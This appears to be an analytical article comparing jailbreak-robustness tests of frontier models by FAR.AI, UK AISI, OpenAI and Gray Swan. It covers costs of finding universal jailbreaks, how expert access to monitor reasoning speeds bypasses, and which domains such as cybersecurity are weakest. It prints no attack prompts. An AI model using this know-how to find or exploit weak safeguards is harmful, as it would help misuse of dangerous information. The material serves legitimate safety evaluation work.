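Biology is the only domain in which random search found no universal jailbreak of Grok 4.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro, and the only one in which their services blocked most plain requests. This is some of the best outside evidence that guardrails help, because comparing domains within each model holds its general abilities constant. It isn't conclusive, since the developers may also have trained these models more heavily to refuse biology requests. The graders also performed worst in biology, missing a third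 of the real jailbreaks in the hand-labeled sample.

A filter that blocks only some plain requests seems to help much less. Grok's service blocked 39 percent of plain chemistry requests, but chemistry was still its cheapest domain to break. A defense can also be strong without blocking requests before the model answers. GPT-5.6 Sol's service let through nearly all the plain chemistry requests, yet no attack was universal there, so the defense must have come from the model's refusals or later checks.

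FAR.AI treats resistance to these attacks as a minimum standard for safeguards. It argues that rival companies already stop them with publicly described defenses, so if a model fails, its developer could close the gaps with known methods. That seems right for Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Passing shows much less, because FAR.AI publishes its general approach and a developer could train a model against attacks of this kind without making it much safer against others.

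### How to price a jailbreak

The $58 and $278 are simple averages: what FAR.AI spent on a model, divided by the number of universal jailbreaks it found. Someone who wants only one has a somewhat different problem, because they have to be sure that a technique works reliably before they stop looking. The costs by domain in the table above come from a model of such an attacker:

cost = price per request × requests per attack tried × attacks tried per success × correction for near-duplicates

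The attacker tries each attack on eight requests and drops it if it works on fewer than four. The remaining attacks go through a longer test, for a total of 103 requests each. An attack with a true success rate of 75 percent has at most a 5 percent chance of passing this test, while one with a true rate of 85 percent has about an 80 percent chance.

For example, suppose a request costs 5 cents, 20 percent of attacks survive the first test, and 2 percent are universal. On average, the attacker sends 8 + 0.20 × 95 = 27 requests per attack and tries 50 attacks, so the expected cost is about $68. The last factor raises this cost if the successful attacks are mostly variations on one idea, because ten versions of one trick are harder to find at random than ten different tricks.

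The estimated cost of a jailbreak depends on how it is measured. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), FAR.AI's announcement, puts the cost of breaking Grok 4.5 in the cyber domain at $24, while modeling a careful attacker gives $206. The announcement also states that $58 was enough to develop an attack that worked in every domain. The technical report doesn't support that, since $58 is the average cost of an attack that is universal in at least one domain, and neither search found a universal attack for biology on Grok 4.5. The ranking of the models is more robust than the cost estimates, and it stayed the same whichever settings the researchers changed.

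A search that finds no universal jailbreak can still give a lower limit on the average number of attempts an attacker would need. If a share p of all possible random attacks is universal, the chance that N of them include none is (1 − p)^N. Setting this to 5 percent gives p ≈ 3/N, known as the rule of three. With 1,000 attacks and no success, p is at most about 0.3 percent with 95 percent confidence, so an attacker drawing from the same pool would need at least 333 attempts on average. FAR.AI converts this to a cost of $14,200.

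The $14,200 figure mainly reflects how long the researchers searched, not the strength of Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. FAR.AI gives the same figure for every model and domain without a success, including biology on Grok 4.5. The true cost could be far higher, or the pool may contain no universal jailbreak. The figure is also a lower bound on the average cost, so a lucky attacker could pay less. If the average were exactly $14,200, someone who spent a tenth of that would still have about a 10 percent chance of success.

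Most importantly, the estimate assumes an attacker who draws fixed attacks from FAR.AI's pool. Timm and colleagues left out adaptive attacks because they cost too much to run against every model and request. Automated adaptive searches can also work against deployed classifiers, and the researchers expect them to help most on the best-defended models, where fixed attacks stop making progress. FAR.AI's Adam Gleave said in *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?*, a Cognitive Revolution interview about the leaderboard, that the test was deliberately not the hardest possible.

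### Tests by the UK AI Security Institute

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) runs a harder test, in which its experts work with developers, often before a release, and adapt their attacks to each system. According to UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, by December 2025 they had found universal jailbreaks in every system they had tested. The answers they obtained were nearly as accurate as those of a similarly capable model without safeguards.

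The institute measures a defense by how long its experts need to find a universal jailbreak. It compares two leading systems released six months apart in 2024 and 2025, using requests about biological misuse. Finding a jailbreak took 10 minutes for the earlier system and over seven hours for the later one, roughly 40 times as long.

Part of that difference arises because a publicly known weakness worked on the earlier system, while the later one required a new technique. The expert time needed for a bypass can therefore rise sharply when a developer patches published attacks and fall just as sharply when someone publishes a new one. Two systems are also weak evidence of a trend. But the increase came as several companies added classifiers and began to look for universal jailbreaks and fix them quickly, and the institute credits those measures for the improvement.

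Progress was very uneven. Some recent systems still fell to basic jailbreaks that anyone can find, while others took specialists many hours to break. The same model could be well defended against biological misuse but poorly defended against other kinds. Even within one category of misuse, models answered some malicious requests without any jailbreak. Seven months later, FAR.AI also found that biology was well protected on models that were otherwise cheap to break.

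Protection also depends on how people access a model. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can cheaply train away its refusals, and the developer can't patch copies that others are running. Even an unmodified open-weight model can have weak safeguards. FAR.AI's *Security Stress Test* (2026) reports that attackers with little skill got past the built-in safeguards of DeepSeek-V4-Pro 98 to 100 percent of the time in every domain tested. A public jailbreak written for the model's predecessor worked unchanged.

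UK AISI found a very weak relationship between models' scores on the science test GPQA and their resistance in a public competition to attack AI agents. The R² was 0.097, which means that differences in capability accounted for less than a tenth of the variation in robustness. The competition was about agents and covered many kinds of request, so the result may not apply to questions about weapons. The institute attributes robustness mostly to how much a company invests in its defenses, which would also explain why one model can resist attacks well in biology and poorly in everything else.

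In 2026, the institute tested GPT-5.5. The Decoder reports that the institute took six hours to develop a universal jailbreak that worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI supplied, including multi-step agentic tasks. OpenAI then updated the safeguards several times, but a configuration problem kept the institute from verifying how effective the final version was.

FAR.AI also tested GPT-5.5, in the week of June 29, and none of its 1,500 attacks was universal in any domain. The updates may partly explain this, and so may the method, since in six hours an expert can try an idea, see why it failed and try again many times. At an assumed $200 an hour, the institute's search would have cost $1,200, less than a tenth of FAR.AI's lower limit for the next model.

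### Why GPT-5.6 passed one test and failed the other

OpenAI's system card for the GPT-5.6 models reports that UK AISI found universal jailbreaks for cybersecurity in GPT-5.6 Sol in every round of testing up to the launch, often developing them within hours. Some let the model carry out long tasks, such as finding vulnerabilities and writing exploits, and they appeared to leave its abilities intact on public tests of offensive skill. OpenAI worked to reproduce and fix each reported jailbreak, but UK AISI expected further testing to turn up similar ones.

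Both results can be right. They differ in at least four ways:

| | FAR.AI | UK AISI |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks | 1,500, fixed in advance | Adapted to the system by experts |
| Access | What any API customer has | The monitor's reasoning, the exact policy wording and live classifier labels |
| Tasks | Single requests, some with a fixed follow-up | Requests and long agentic tasks |
| Version of GPT-5.6 Sol | On public release, after repairs | Before launch, over several rounds |

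Access probably matters a great deal. An ordinary attacker sees a refusal and has to guess its cause, whereas the institute's testers could read why the monitor had flagged an attempt and change that part. For earlier work on biology safeguards, OpenAI also supplied unreleased prototypes and models with some guardrails removed, and switched off some protections so that testers could attack the others one at a time. This access helps the institute find flaws efficiently, but it also makes its times too short to use as estimates for an outsider.

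In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about the institute's work, Davies describes a universal jailbreak as a recipe that keeps producing harmful and accurate information over the many interactions a harmful project needs. An attack could pass FAR.AI's threshold by getting one good answer to each of 54 separate questions, but fail to meet the institute's definition because it breaks down in the middle of a long task.

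A skilled, patient criminal would be more effective than a random search but less effective than the institute's experts, who had more information. Neither test shows how effective such a criminal would be, because the experts had both unusual skill and unusual access. Giving the same experts only an ordinary customer's account and measuring how much longer they took would help separate the two effects.

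OpenAI took the best universal jailbreak from its own 700,000 GPU hours of automated searching and tested it on CyberGym, a set of cybersecurity tasks that can take hundreds of tool calls. With blocking switched off, the model solved 83.0 percent of the tasks under the jailbreak and 83.6 percent without it, so the jailbreak barely reduced its ability. With the safeguards on, the attack succeeded on 10.0 percent of the tasks, and on none after OpenAI strengthened them.

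Long tasks help the defender because every step gives the monitor another chance to stop the attack. If a task takes 200 steps and the monitor has an independent 1 percent chance of stopping each one, only 13 percent of attempts will reach the end. The institute's success on long tasks is therefore more worrying than success on single questions would be. The drop to zero was measured on one known attack, which OpenAI had used to design the repairs.

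Four private red-teaming organizations also attacked the system for over a month, with access to the monitor's reasoning and labels. OpenAI reports that it dealt with everything they found before the launch.

Results in the system card may help explain why the institute's successes were in cybersecurity. On a deliberately difficult set of examples, OpenAI's monitoring system caught the following percentages of dangerous content.

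| | Prompts | Answers | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 87.7 | 89.7 | 94.8 |
| Cybersecurity | 74.9 | 79.8 | 80.6 |

The monitor missed about one in five cybersecurity examples and one in twenty biology examples. If "overall" means that it caught either the prompt or the answer, checking the prompt as well as the answer raised the detection rate by 5.1 percentage points in biology but only 0.8 in cybersecurity, so the two cybersecurity checks evidently miss nearly the same examples.

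GPT-5.6 Sol's own refusals also differed from GPT-5.5's. On severe biology requests, it avoided an unsafe answer 94.3 percent of the time, slightly less than GPT-5.5's 95.8 percent. On harmless biology requests, it avoided an unnecessary refusal 98.9 percent of the time, up from 91.7 percent. OpenAI in effect accepted a few more unsafe answers from the model in exchange for far fewer unnecessary refusals, with the monitor there to catch the additional unsafe answers. On cybersecurity requests from real traffic, the model's safety score rose from 92.8 to 98.1 percent.

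### Results for the newest models

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra after these tests. In its safety overview, OpenAI calls the model significantly more robust to jailbreaks than GPT-5.6 Sol, including over longer tasks, and attributes this partly to new training techniques. The company can also make the model refuse more readily for users it has flagged as high-risk. It reran jailbreaks from earlier rounds to make sure they no longer worked and, according to its system card, ran new rounds of red-teaming with its latest automated attackers. Rerunning old jailbreaks is a static test that mostly shows that the patches held. The new rounds are better evidence, though OpenAI was testing its own model.

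The most recent independent results come from the security company Gray Swan, which tests models with a private set of single-turn and multi-turn jailbreaks. Its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* reports the chance that a single attempt gets past the safeguards. The table adds the chance of at least one success in ten attempts, assuming the attempts are independent.

| Model, November 2026 | Chemical, one attempt | Chemical, ten attempts | Biological, one attempt | Biological, ten attempts |
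|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 1.4% | 13% | 2.9% | 25% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 2.3% | 21% | 3.3% | 29% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 5.7% | 44% | 6.2% | 47% |

The figures for ten attempts are probably too high, because a prompt that fails once tends to fail again. This kind of benchmark also doesn't measure the effect of account bans.

Google may have greatly improved its safeguards since FAR.AI found hundreds of universal jailbreaks in Gemini 3.1 Pro, but comparing FAR.AI's results with Gray Swan's can't establish this. Gray Swan counts single successes, while FAR.AI counts techniques that work on three quarters of a domain, and the two used different attacks and requests. Comparisons within Gray Swan's table are fairer, and there Gemini 4 Neon was two to four times as easy to break as GPT-6.2 Astra.

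Gray Swan also ran a public competition from November 16 to 27. Its 4,508 participants made 5.7 million attempts, of which 2.8 percent succeeded. The success rate ranged from 0.3 percent against GPT-6.1 Terra to 11.4 percent against Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. About a quarter of the participants succeeded at least once, and they averaged 133 successes each. An average over all participants is therefore a poor measure of what a skilled attacker can do.

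On December 1, 2026, Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* introduced an index that rewards models both for refusing harmful requests and for answering harmless ones on the same subjects, so a model can't score well by refusing everything. But a model can raise its score by answering more harmless questions without resisting any more attacks, and a high score isn't evidence that it has no universal jailbreak.

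The index also tests open and closed models differently. Artificial Analysis tests a closed model through its developer's own service, and runs an open one locally without any safety classifiers. That is reasonable if the aim is to simulate a motivated attacker, who would switch the classifiers off. However, a gap between the scores of an open and a closed model may come from the guardrails, the training or both.

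Ferreira (2026) reports in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* that the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of large AI developers, proposed a common rating system for jailbreaks in November. The criteria include capability gain, scope and ease of use, and resemble those of Anthropic's draft scale. A shared scale for reported jailbreaks would not help compare searches of different lengths that find none.

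FAR.AI's result of zero applies to Claude Fable 5 as it stood in mid-July, when its service blocked every plain request in the test. Anthropic has since changed both the filters and the model, so the July result is weak evidence about Claude Fable 5.2. Someone would have to run the attacks again to find out how the newer version performs.
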